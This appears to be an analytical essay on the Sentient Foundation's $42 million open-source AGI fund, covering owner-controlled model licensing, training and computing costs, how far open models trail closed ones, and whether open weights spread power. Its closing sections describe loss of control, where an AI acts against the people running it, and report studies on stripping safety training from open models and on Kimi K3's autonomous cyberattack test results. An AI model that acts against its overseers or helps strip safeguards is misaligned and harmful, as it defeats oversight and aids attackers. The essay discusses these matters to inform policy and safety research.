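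Suppose a retired teacher asks Dobby whether to put half her savings into crypto. She needs an honest account of the risks. The community trained Dobby to favor crypto and may want it to keep doing so, while the owner may care mainly that somebody pays for the question. Oh and colleagues discuss a milder case, in which a user tells the model to pretend it lost its savings and explain why Bitcoin is a scam. They treat this as an attack the model should resist. But a student preparing for a debate could reasonably make the same request, and a model that resisted it would be putting its community's preferences ahead of the student's needs.

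The best argument for loyalty to a community is that every model reflects somebody's choices. A few companies now make those choices for hundreds of millions of people. If many communities built their own models, users could pick one whose values they shared. Sentient was also open about Dobby's views, so nobody who read the description would expect neutral financial advice from it.

However, the "community" may be a narrow group. Oh and colleagues propose weighting members' opinions by their stake, so a few large holders could outvote thousands of small ones. They also say that Dobby's training data came from a small campaign, although Fireworks AI describes the model as owned and controlled by about 700,000 people. The values Dobby learned also suit its maker, which has since issued its own crypto token.

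A more sensible rule would let the owner or community decide what a model refuses to do, as long as they publish those limits, and would require the model to serve the user honestly within them. A model could then decline to give any financial advice, but it couldn't play down the risks of crypto to someone who asked about them. Communities would still have plenty of influence, since they could also choose the model's tone and specialties.

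### Whether owner control is compatible with open source

Full OML doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, because it requires permission for every question. Cheng and colleagues also say that users may fine-tune their copies only with the owner's approval, and the penalty for changing a model's values would apply to a kind of modification that open source is supposed to allow.

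Oh and colleagues call OML 1.0 "semi-open", which is fair. They say a planned successor, OML 2.0, will be fully open source, but the model would run only with a cryptographic signature from the community. Anyone could download the files, but the community could make them unusable by refusing to sign, including old versions that users had already downloaded.

An OML model could still be better than a closed one. The owner couldn't secretly alter a copy a user had already downloaded, and with some methods the user's data could stay on the user's machine. A company that would otherwise publish nothing might release a model on these terms. "Downloadable with permission" would be a clearer description of such a model than "open source".

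A developer can also use fingerprints alone and publish the model under a true open-source licence. Users then lose at most a little performance. If somebody else claimed credit for the model, the developer could show who made it, which might help to win customers, sponsors or grants. But the developer couldn't charge people for running the model.

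## What $42 million buys

$42 million is a great deal of money for people who maintain open-source software, but it is less than the companies that Sentient wants open-source AI to compete with spend in a day. The foundation hasn't said how large its awards will be, so the total is the only figure outsiders can use for comparison.

### Frontier spending

OpenAI made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, on revenue of $10 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. The quarter had 92 days, or 2,208 hours:

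*$10.9 billion ÷ 2,208 hours ≈ $4.94 million an hour*

*$42 million ÷ $4.94 million an hour ≈ 8.5 hours*

The program would therefore cover OpenAI's adjusted loss for about eight and a half hours. The adjusted figure leaves out some costs, including the shares OpenAI gives its staff. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report on the same results, puts the cost of those shares at $2.6 billion for the quarter. Including that cost in the loss cuts the time to just under seven hours. Neither loss is the same as cash spent.

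A loss is also a poor measure of what a company spends, because it depends on how much customers pay. Anthropic's operating loss for the same quarter was only $567 million, so $42 million would cover it for almost a week. But its revenue was $16.96 billion, so its costs came to about $17.5 billion. OpenAI's adjusted costs were about $20.9 billion. The $42 million would cover 5.3 hours of Anthropic's costs or 4.4 hours of OpenAI's. The gap between the two figures means little, because the companies count sales through partners differently.

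Much of that money goes toward answering customers' requests, which the foundation doesn't have to pay for. But even if OpenAI spent only a tenth of it on developing new models, $42 million would cover less than two days of that work.

### Computing time and salaries

Computing power is usually sold by the hour for each chip, and the standard chip is Nvidia's H100. Dina (2026) explains in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* that the market had no published price, so two companies could pay very different rates for identical capacity without knowing it.

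EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that completed H100 rentals from specialist cloud companies averaged $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. One such company, Nebius, raised its on-demand price to $4.50 on 1 October, according to 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. The newer B200 does more than twice as much work per hour, but EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put its price at $9.52 an hour in late November.

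| Chip and type of price | Price per hour | Hours for $42 million | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, completed rentals | $2.74 | 15.3 million | 21 months |
| H100, median advertised | $3.53 | 11.9 million | 16 months |
| H100, Nebius on demand | $4.50 | 9.3 million | 13 months |
| B200, Nebius on demand | $8.50 | 4.9 million | 7 months |
| B200, implied market price | $9.52 | 4.4 million | 6 months |

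A careful buyer could probably get close to the price in the top row by signing a long contract. A lone developer who needs eight chips at short notice will pay closer to the Nebius price. The foundation could help at no extra cost by renting chips in bulk and passing the hours on to its grantees.

How much computing $42 million buys also depends on when it is spent. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows the H100 price falling from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026, which more than doubled the hours the same money could buy. Prices have risen more recently. The Nebius increase alone, from $3.85, cut what $42 million would buy there by 1.6 million H100 hours.

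At $2.74 an hour, $42 million would rent about 15 million H100 hours, enough to keep a university laboratory busy for years. But OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips. The program could rent 100,000 H100s for six days and nine hours. Renting them for three months would cost about $592 million, 14 times the program's budget.

The money goes further on people. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, including taxes and equipment, $42 million pays for 210 engineer-years, or 42 people for five years. In countries with lower salaries, it might pay for twice as many. The foundation can't outbid the large companies for staff, since OpenAI gives its employees about $42 million in shares every day and a half. But it can pay people who want to do open-source work and now do it in the evenings.

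### What it costs to train an open-weight model

DeepSeek published the best-known figure in its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model. The final training run took 2.788 million GPU hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, and cost $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. At the October 2026 price, the run would cost $7.6 million, so $42 million would pay for it five and a half times.

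The Allen Institute for AI gave a comparable estimate in 2025 for Olmo 3, one of its fully open models. Training the largest version, with 32 billion weights, took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s:

*1,024 chips × 56 days × 24 hours ≈ 1.38 million hours*

*1.38 million hours × $2 ≈ $2.75 million*

These sums cover only one successful final training run by people who already know how to do it. DeepSeek's report states that its figure leaves out earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. In November 2025, CNBC reported that Moonshot AI had trained Kimi K2 Thinking, another strong open-weight model, for $4.6 million. The company's founder replied that the number wasn't official and that the cost was hard to state because so much of it was research and experiments.

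That research can cost more than the run it leads to. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, and that only a minority of it went to the final training runs of released models. Outside analysts estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on chips. That figure overstates the cost of V3, since the chips also served other models and DeepSeek's parent company, but V3's $5.6 million training run depended on that larger investment.

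A simple formula separates the parts. If a team spends *r* dollars on experimental computing for every dollar of the final run, then:

*Total cost = final run × (1 + r) + staff*

For a model like V3 at today's rents, with *r* = 4, the computing costs $38.2 million. That leaves $3.8 million for staff, or 19 engineer-years, and the program would produce one model. With *r* = 1, it could pay for two models, with $5.7 million for staff on each. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows the value of *r* for V3.

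The right value for a new team is also probably lower than it was for DeepSeek, because DeepSeek and the Allen Institute published so much of what they learned. A team that starts from Olmo's public code and data doesn't have to repeat every failed experiment. A fund could strengthen this advantage of openness by asking grantees to publish their failures. But openness helps a team catch up more than it helps it get ahead, because V3 is two years old and a team at the frontier has to find out for itself what works next.

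Improving a model that somebody else has released is much cheaper. DeepSeek's researchers reported in *Nature* in 2025 that turning V3 into R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, cost $294,000 in computing. At that price, $42 million would pay for 142 such projects. The $294,000 again excludes the cost of V3 itself, but anyone who starts from a downloaded open-weight model doesn't have to pay that cost.

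### How many awards it could fund

The Open Source for Science Fund's *Meet Our Inaugural Cohort* (2026) announced $10.1 million over two years for 18 projects that maintain software for biologists, an average of about $561,000 each. At that average, $42 million would fund about 75 projects. At the OpenAI Foundation's average grant of about $307,000, it would fund about 137 recipients. This second comparison is looser because the foundation's grants go to American community groups, arts organisations and newsrooms, which may spend the money as they like.

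The science fund's average combines two kinds of grant of very different sizes. Ten grants went to tools for a particular field and averaged $250,000, the most that track allowed. Eight went to shared libraries or groups of related projects and averaged $950,000. Sentient's money would cover 168 grants of the smaller kind or 44 of the larger. All these estimates leave out the foundation's investments and running costs, so the actual number of grants will be lower.

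Sentient is likely to receive more applications than it can fund. The Open Source for Science Fund, which covered only biology, received 423 letters of intent from 33 countries for its 18 grants and turned away many proposals it considered strong. If Sentient attracted as many serious applicants and gave each winner $561,000, it would have to reject more than four in five.

### Whether it is one of the largest commitments

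The Next Web described the program as one of the largest commitments "dedicated exclusively" to people building AGI in the open. It offered no comparison. Several funders have set aside more for open AI or for AI in the public interest, on different terms:

| Funder | Sum | Purpose | Conditions | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient Foundation | $42 million | Open-source AGI | At least one critical component open | No awards announced by early December 2026 |
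| Current AI | Over $400 million | A free public alternative to the large companies' AI | Backers expect no financial return | Had just begun spending in July 2026 |
| US National Science Foundation and Nvidia | $152 million | Fully open models for scientists | One recipient, the Allen Institute for AI | Announced August 2025, for five years' work |
| Humanity AI | $500 million over five years | AI that serves the public in the United States | Its $10 million open call favors open models | Applications for the call closed in October 2026 |
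| NLnet | Not stated in its October announcement | Free and open technology of all kinds | All results must be open | Named 47 projects in October 2026 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Not stated in its 2025 announcement | Open-source AI outside the major laboratories | Grants, with no stake taken | Named its third batch in June 2025 |

The claim is hardest to defend when Sentient is compared with Current AI, whose aims overlap heavily with its own. Stanciuc reports that Current AI hopes to raise $2.5 billion over five years, which would make it about 60 times the size of Sentient's program. Current AI is building its own public technology and doesn't call it AGI. Sentient's defenders could point to that difference, but a developer who wants a strong open model has little reason to care what the funder calls it.

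The grant to the Allen Institute is smaller, but the comparison is nearly as damaging to Sentient because the grant pays for models that meet a much stricter standard of openness than Sentient asks for. Nvidia is providing about half of the grant. Humanity AI and NLnet are weaker comparisons. Humanity AI pays mostly for work on education, jobs and culture, some of which may not involve a model. NLnet funds much besides AI, and its first grant to a project is usually no more than €50,000.

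Private investors have put far more into open models than any of these funders. Reflection AI, an American startup that plans to release the weights of frontier models, raised $2 billion in October 2025, about 48 times Sentient's sum. Its investors funded a single company and expect a profit, but part of Sentient's program also consists of investments, so the two differ partly in scale.

The claim is easier to defend if it covers only programs that pay many outside developers of open-source AI, since few sizable rivals do this. Even then, "exclusively" is doubtful because recipients may keep most of their technology closed. A more defensible description would be "one of the larger funds open to independent developers of open-source AI".

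Most of the money in the table has not yet been paid out. A fund that pays out $42 million in two years could easily do more for developers in that time than one that has pledged ten times as much and spends it slowly. Sentient could come out ahead of larger funds on this measure, but it would have to publish its payments to show that.

### Where small sums matter

A small grant can do the most good when many people use the result and the work needs more skill than computing power. Maintaining shared tools best meets both conditions.

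Radovanovic and Bornstein list SGLang, free software for running models efficiently, among the recipients of Andreessen Horowitz's grants. They say it processes trillions of tokens a day. If it handles just one trillion, and running a model costs $1 per million tokens, its users spend $1 million a day on computing. An engineer who made the software 1% more efficient would save them $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. If a $250,000 grant funded that work, users would save the amount of the grant in 25 days.

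The savings would go to whoever runs the models, including some large companies that could reasonably pay for the work themselves, as some do. A sensible funder would therefore leave the most popular tools to their corporate users and look for tools that many people need but no company supports.

NumPy, a free Python library for calculating with large grids of numbers, used to be in that position. Much machine learning software depends on it. Volunteers maintained it for more than a decade before its first grant, in 2017. The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation gave $645,020 to the University of California, Berkeley, which hired developers to work on NumPy full time. They helped fix old problems and add a new system for generating random numbers, which the project released in 2019.

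The Sloan Foundation soon added a similar amount, so the changes weren't all due to the Moore grant, and volunteers might have made some of them later. Still, the Moore grant, equal to 1.5% of Sentient's program, gave one of the most widely used libraries in AI its first paid developers. The Open Source for Science Fund is now trying something similar with scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library, but it announced that grant only on 30 November.

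Evaluation is also affordable. A good test needs people who can write hard problems and check the answers, and once it is built, the whole field can use it. Andreessen Horowitz's 2025 batch included ARC Prize, whose test became part of the argument over whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI, and SWE-bench, which measures whether AI can fix real software bugs. Running the tests is getting more expensive because an agent may work for hours on each problem. A funder could cover that cost for independent testers, who otherwise have to rely on free access from the companies they are testing.

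Datasets vary more in cost. A few experts can assemble several thousand worked examples in an unusual language or a medical specialty for less than it costs to employ one engineer. A collection large enough to train a model from scratch takes a lot of computing to filter and raises problems of copyright and consent. Snorkel AI's $3 million program is about the right size for the smaller, expert-made datasets.

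The foundation could support all of this at once. For example, it could divide the money as follows:

- $12 million for 40 maintainers' projects, at $300,000 each
- $10 million for 20 tests and datasets, at $500,000 each
- $10 million for shared computing, or 3.6 million H100 hours at the October price
- $10 million for 40 investments the size of the one in Lantern, the invented startup

The computing in this budget would be more than DeepSeek used for V3's final training run. Divided among 100 teams, it would give each of them 36,500 chip-hours, enough to run 50 chips for a month. A team could use that to adapt an existing model or test an idea on a small one. It would not be enough to train a frontier model, since 100,000 chips would use it up in 22 minutes.

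## Whether open AGI would spread power

The Sentient Foundation's main reason for funding open AI is political. It expects AGI to be very powerful and doesn't want a few companies to own it. In its launch release, the Sentient Foundation objected that private corporations control ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude, and so put "the priorities of shareholders" ahead of society's. It doesn't set out the argument in steps, but its statements imply five premises:

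1. AGI will give great power to whoever controls it.
2. Closed development will leave that control with a few companies.
3. Open release will spread control much more widely.
4. Open models can catch up with closed ones.
5. They need outside funding to do so.

The claim that open release spreads control is the weakest of these, because people need much more than a model's weights to use it.

### Control of AGI and the OPEC comparison

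Owning the best AI doesn't by itself make a company powerful. Anthropic had built some of the most capable AI in the world, but the US government could still stop the company from offering it. In June 2026 the government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026).

The foundation could reply that AGI would weaken the usual restraints on power. Governments and companies depend on thousands of people to do their work, and those people can refuse, resign or talk to the press. If AI did the work, whoever controlled it would need far fewer people. This is a serious reason to worry about AGI. But it applies to governments at least as much as to companies, and the foundation talks mainly about companies.

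The obvious objection to the second premise is that AI companies compete. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months. Monopolists rarely cut prices like that. However, prices can fall even in a market with very few sellers. Dellinger's *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, calling the leading closed laboratories "already a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue". Dellinger adds that Sacks reportedly holds nearly 500 stakes in companies with ties to AI, so he isn't a neutral source.

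Competition also doesn't help customers if a government cuts them off. TechNews' *拒絕 AI 壟斷，中等強國組「開源聯盟」奪回全球科技主權* (2026) reports that the suspension of Mythos caused alarm outside the United States, and that Mozilla's president saw open-source AI led by middle powers emerging as an alternative. Users who had downloaded a model could have kept running it.

OPEC is a poor comparison because AI companies have no agreement to restrict supply, and because a company with enough chips and skill can train a rival model, whereas a country without oil can't create any. The closest thing to a cartel in AI was an attempt to cooperate on safety. In September, Linford (2026), in *OpenAI Implements Public Reporting System, Suleyman Declares AI "Not Conscious" and "Subordinate"*, reported that Meta's chief executive had broken with a safety compact among four laboratories. The head of the Federal Trade Commission,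 which enforces American competition law, had meanwhile warned that exemptions from that law could entrench the leading companies. An agreement to slow down would restrict supply even if its members had good reasons for it. But this coalition broke up, whereas OPEC has lasted for over sixty years.

### How far behind open models are

The best-known open model of 2026 is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled on 17 July. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion of them at a time. It can do this because much of the model consists of 896 groups of weights, called "experts", and it selects 16 of these groups for each token. It can take in up to a million tokens of text, images and video at once.

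Moonshot AI reports that K3 built a working compiler for graphics chips from scratch, and that an early version of the model did most of the team's work on speeding up the small programs that run on such chips. But the company's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* acknowledges that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The gap varies by task. In figures that Mozilla collected, mostly from the models' developers, K3 scored 88.3 on a test of work in a computer terminal, against 88.8 for Sol. On real software repairs, it scored 81.2, against 86.6 for Fable 5. K3 took first place in a website-building contest in which developers voted without knowing which model had built each site.

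K3 did worst on professional knowledge work, where Fable 5 led by 92 points on the Elo scale, which chess players also use. Such a lead corresponds to the following chance of winning a single comparison:

*1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−92/400)) ≈ 63%*

Fable 5 would therefore do better about five times in eight. That is a clear advantage, but K3 would still win often.

In mid-September, headlines put open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones. The figure comes from version 1.1 of Mozilla's report, which used data from METR, an organisation that tests AI. METR rates tasks by how long they take skilled people. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes successfully half the time. Mozilla fitted trends to these horizons and estimated how long open models took to reach the level of closed ones. Since the closed models' horizon doubled every 5.5 months, a lag of 4.4 months meant that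 it was longer by a factor of:

*2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74*

When a closed model succeeds at twelve-hour tasks half the time, the best open model does so at tasks of about seven hours. Mozilla also found that the length of tasks open models can do was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months.

That forecast deserves little confidence. Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction, and small changes in either doubling time would move the date a lot. Mozilla also campaigns for open AI, and its technology chief has described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The 4.4-month figure is more trustworthy, because Epoch AI used a different measure and found an average lag of four months for 2026.

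*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate, from 3 December. It counts the days between a publicly available closed model first reaching an open model's score on a combined index and the release of the open model's weights. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, because the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on its release on 1 December.

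Two sources suggest that the gap is wider in some specialties: *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and *Open-weight models*, a list of Epoch AI's findings.

| Ability tested | Open model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | Kimi K3 | 95 days at release | Raschka |
| Overall | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December | Raschka |
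| Overall | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release | Raschka |
| Overall | Best open models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Long tasks | Trend across models | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Furniture assembly from photographs | Best open models | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

Open models are clearly staying within months of closed ones, but it is less clear that the gap is shrinking. Epoch AI's average for the lag was about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Raschka's figure for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, is 71 days, about the same as for Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI did find that the gap in cybersecurity had narrowed, after standing at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The foundation said in February that DeepSeek and Qwen had proven that open models can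 "match or even surpass" closed ones. That is true of particular tasks, but a closed model leads on every overall measure cited here.

All these estimates also leave out models that companies use privately, as Raschka points out. This omission matters a lot for questions of power, because a company can use its best model for its own research months before anyone else sees it.

A constant lag could also become more serious if progress sped up. If the closed models' horizon doubled every month rather than every 5.5 months, a 4.4-month lag would make it 21 times as long as the open models' horizon, rather than 1.74 times. Open developers might speed up as well, since they could use AI in their research too.

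### The dispute over distillation

Some of the open models' progress may depend on the closed ones. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's weights, and copying good answers is much cheaper than finding them by trial and error.

In July the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). A White House official also alleged that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips to build K3, but the head of Nvidia disagreed (Stan, *White House*, 2026). China rejected the claims and insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*,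 2026).

Moonshot probably had too little time with Fable 5 for it to explain much of K3's ability. Raschka's figures imply that Fable 5 became public on 9 June, only 38 days before Moonshot unveiled K3, and the US government withdrew it during that time. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers in the last stages of training, but is unlikely to have used them for most of the training of a model this size. It might also have distilled earlier models. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI and strongly criticises open weights, tried K3 and didn't think distillation could explain its performance. His view has some credibility because the opposite conclusion would have suited his employer.

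If distillation does matter a great deal, the fourth premise is doubtful. Open developers could stay a few months behind for as long as closed companies sold access to their best models, but they would struggle to overtake those companies. A closed company could also widen the gap by keeping its best model to itself. The foundation's best reply is that a follower can limit a leader's power without overtaking it. A customer who can get nearly the same quality elsewhere won't accept very high prices or unreasonable terms.

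*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) supports this reply. It argues that K3 and GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, can do many of the coding tasks that produced most of Anthropic's growth, whereas hardly anyone used DeepSeek's R1 for valuable work in 2025. Ball draws a gloomier conclusion from the same competition. He says open weights discourage companies from investing in AI and will end with the state providing it, which he calls "full AI communism". He has an obvious interest in the matter, but his worry about investment is reasonable, because if free models took most of the profit out of AI, somebody else would have to pay for the next advance.

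### What stays concentrated when weights are free

Sachi Kamiya followed her remark about OPEC with a promise about intelligence: "We're making it air", as The Next Web quotes her. Air costs nothing to breathe, but running a large model costs a great deal. Compressed to half a byte per weight, K3 would take up 1.4 terabytes. Just to hold it in memory would take 18 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. At the October price of $2.74 an hour for each chip:

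*18 × $2.74 ≈ $49 an hour, or about $432,000 a year*

A hospital group or a large university could afford this, though a household couldn't, and one installation could serve many people. Open release therefore gives direct control of the strongest models mainly to organisations, and everyone else rents access from them. That still spreads power, since customers can choose among hosts, but less than the foundation promises.

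Small models are closer to being available to everyone. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without any signal. Models with under a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads from Hugging Face, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). They are useful and nearly free to run, but they are not AGI.

**Chips and data centres.** Moonshot didn't have enough computing power for K3 and stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the launch, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, told Krywko that publishing the weights lets a company use "all that extra compute capacity" that others have built. This is more attractive to Chinese laboratories because American export controls have left them short of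 chips. But it also gives more business to the owners of data centres. The largest owners include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the kind of company whose power the foundation wants to limit.

Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about data that the Open Source Initiative requires. Outsiders can modify such a model but can't rebuild it, so they depend on its maker for the next version.

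Open models reach many people. In August, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights. OpenRouter's customers like to switch between models, so this probably overstates the open share of the whole market. Most downloads also go to a few models. The AI Wire reports that 1.5% of the repositories on Hugging Face receive 99.2% of the downloads. Developers in Mozilla's survey got open models into finished products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla blames on poor tools.

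Chinese companies built seven of the eight open models in OpenRouter's top ten, and any of them could stop publishing. Other companies already hold back some of their models. Meta popularised open weights with Llama, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through an API. It lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max the same way, although the foundation names Qwen as proof that open AI can win and Alibaba Cloud supports its program. Ball thinks Chinese companies publish because they are behind and few people would pay for their models. If he is right, catching up would give them less reason to publish.

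Users could keep the weights they had already downloaded, but these would soon be outdated. At the pace Mozilla measured, after eleven months the best closed models would be able to do tasks four times as long. Some new open releases would continue. Amazon has published Ergo, and Mistral, a French company, released the weights of its Large 4 in late October. A public consortium in Switzerland has trained a national model on public supercomputers and published its weights, data and training code. But by Raschka's measure, losing the Chinese models would set open models back by about three months.

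### Linux and Android as precedents

The foundation hopes AGI will follow the example of Linux, which it says runs most of the world's servers. Linux shows that rivals can share something valuable without any of them owning it. Companies such as Intel and Red Hat pay for much of its development because their own products depend on it, and if one leaves, the others keep funding it.

Companies can't pool their improvements to AI models as easily as they can with Linux. When two companies each fix a fault in Linux, its maintainers can check both changes and add them to the same program. But two companies that fine-tune the same model end up with two different models, and nobody has a reliable way to combine all the improvements. Each company also has to repeat its fine-tuning when the maker releases a new version. Pooling improvements works much better for the software used with models, such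 as llama.cpp.

The foundation also says Android "democratized mobile computing". Under Google's direction, Android did bring cheap smartphones to billions of people, and anyone may use its open code. But outside China most customers also want Google's app store and maps, which are closed. In 2019, American restrictions stopped Google from supplying those services for Huawei's new phones. Huawei could still use Android's open code, but its sales outside China fell sharply. A program that requires only one open component could easily fund projects that depend on closed ones in the same way.

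### Whether open AI needs outside money

The simplest objection to the fifth premise is that Moonshot, DeepSeek and Amazon released their models without a grant from Sentient. Such companies can spend far more than $42 million if they see a commercial reason to publish.

The foundation can answer that commercial reasons don't last, as Meta's change of course suggests. Open developers also earn little from their models' popularity. Mozilla estimated in July that open models did about a third of the world's AI work but received only 4% of the revenue. That is good evidence that the market underpays them, though some of the difference reflects the lower prices that lead many customers to choose open models.

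Outside money is probably most useful for work that no large company will do, such as building tools for deploying open models. These tools cost much less than a model, and better ones would help to spread control by letting more organisations run a model themselves. This is a good argument for the program, but it supports a smaller claim than the one about who will own AGI.

### Other ways to limit concentrated power

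Governments could also use competition law to block mergers between AI companies, forbid exclusive deals for chips, or stop cloud companies from favouring their own models. Supporters of this approach can point to Android as a reason not to rely on openness, because a company can give away its code and still dominate through the products and services around it. But competition cases often take years, and a company several months ahead may have changed the market completely before a court decides.

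Under public computing, a government would build data centres and let universities, small companies and public services run models on them cheaply. Supporters can argue that free weights do little for people who can't afford the chips. The approach complements openness, as the Swiss model shows, but it gives more power to the government that owns the machines. Ball calls the idea of AI as a public utility a "dystopian hellscape". That seems exaggerated for a shared supercomputer, but less so for a state that provided all of a country's AI.

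A third possibility is to regulate access to closed models, much as many countries regulate electricity. The company would keep the weights but would have to serve every lawful customer on published terms. Customers it cut off could appeal. Supporters can argue that this gives people the best model available rather than one from several months ago, and that the company can still stop dangerous uses.

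Regulated access works only as well as the government regulating it. The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos was a government's decision, so requiring Anthropic to serve everyone would not have prevented it. Foreign customers are in the weakest position, because they can't vote for the government that makes the rules and may have no right to appeal. They have the most reason to want a copy of the weights, even an older one, and their own computers to run it on.

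## Whether open AGI can be released safely

A company that discovers a danger in a closed model can change the model or withdraw it. A developer that has published the weights can't, and the case against open AGI grows out of this difference. Its premises are:

1. Nobody can recall published weights.
2. Anyone who holds the weights can undo the model's safety training.
3. The maker can't watch how people use the model, ban anyone or switch it off.
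4. An AGI could do enormous harm.

The first premise is beyond dispute. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that no developer can roll back every copy of a published model or ensure that every copy receives safety updates. The Sentient Foundation can't easily reject the fourth, because its own political argument depends on the claim that AGI will give great power to whoever controls it. The disagreement is about how much the second and third premises matter, and how soon.

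### Misuse and loss of control

The harm in the fourth premise could happen in two ways. In misuse, a person directs the AI to do something harmful, such as breaking into a hospital's computers. In loss of control, the AI acts against the wishes of the people running it, and they can't stop it.

Open release makes misuse easier because the developer cannot give a model to a hospital's security staff while refusing it to a criminal gang. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts potential users into four groups, from ordinary people to organisations with as much skill and computing power as a developer. Altering the largest models takes expertise and expensive hardware, but once one team has removed the safeguards, it can publish that version for everyone else to download.

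The link between open release and loss of control is weaker. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they know of no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Three of the eight contributors work for Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models, so the conclusion suits their employer. It is still a fair judgement of current models. A model that needs racks of chips can't easily run unnoticed on someone else's laptop. A company also runs its strongest models internally before anyone else sees them, and keeping the weights secret doesn't prevent it from losing control of them.

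For AGI, the lack of evidence is less reassuring. Open release may not cause a loss of control, but it removes one of the main remedies. If a closed system turned out to have dangerous goals, its maker could shut down every copy on its servers. The maker of an open system would have to persuade thousands of hosts to shut down theirs, including some who had altered their copies and some who didn't believe the warning.

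### How well safeguards hold

A lot of evidence supports the second premise. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects earlier experiments. In one, researchers undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights for less than $200 in computing. Another team found that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safeguards, so a business could weaken them by accident when adapting a model to its own work. CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, describes a pilot test of how the major models handle requests connected with terrorism. The models generally did poorly, and open-weight models that users had altered to prevent refusals had almost no guardrails left.

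Some open models have few safeguards to remove. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has issued five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025, according to Just Security. CAISI found that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams.

CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested Kimi K3 in July, shortly before Moonshot AI published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. In ExploitBench, a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks, and K3 scored 32%. The other test uses a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A full attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards didn't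 stop it from trying, although nobody had tampered with them.

One success in ten is more worrying than it sounds, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt really had a 10% chance, 20 attempts would give at least one success with a probability of:

*1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%*

Repeated attempts are also cheap. AISI estimated that one long attempt on the same network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. But the simulated network had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the attacker started with a foothold inside it. In a real company, the first failed attempt might alert somebody. The result supports only the conclusion that K3 can attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once somebody gives it access and tells it to.

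### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

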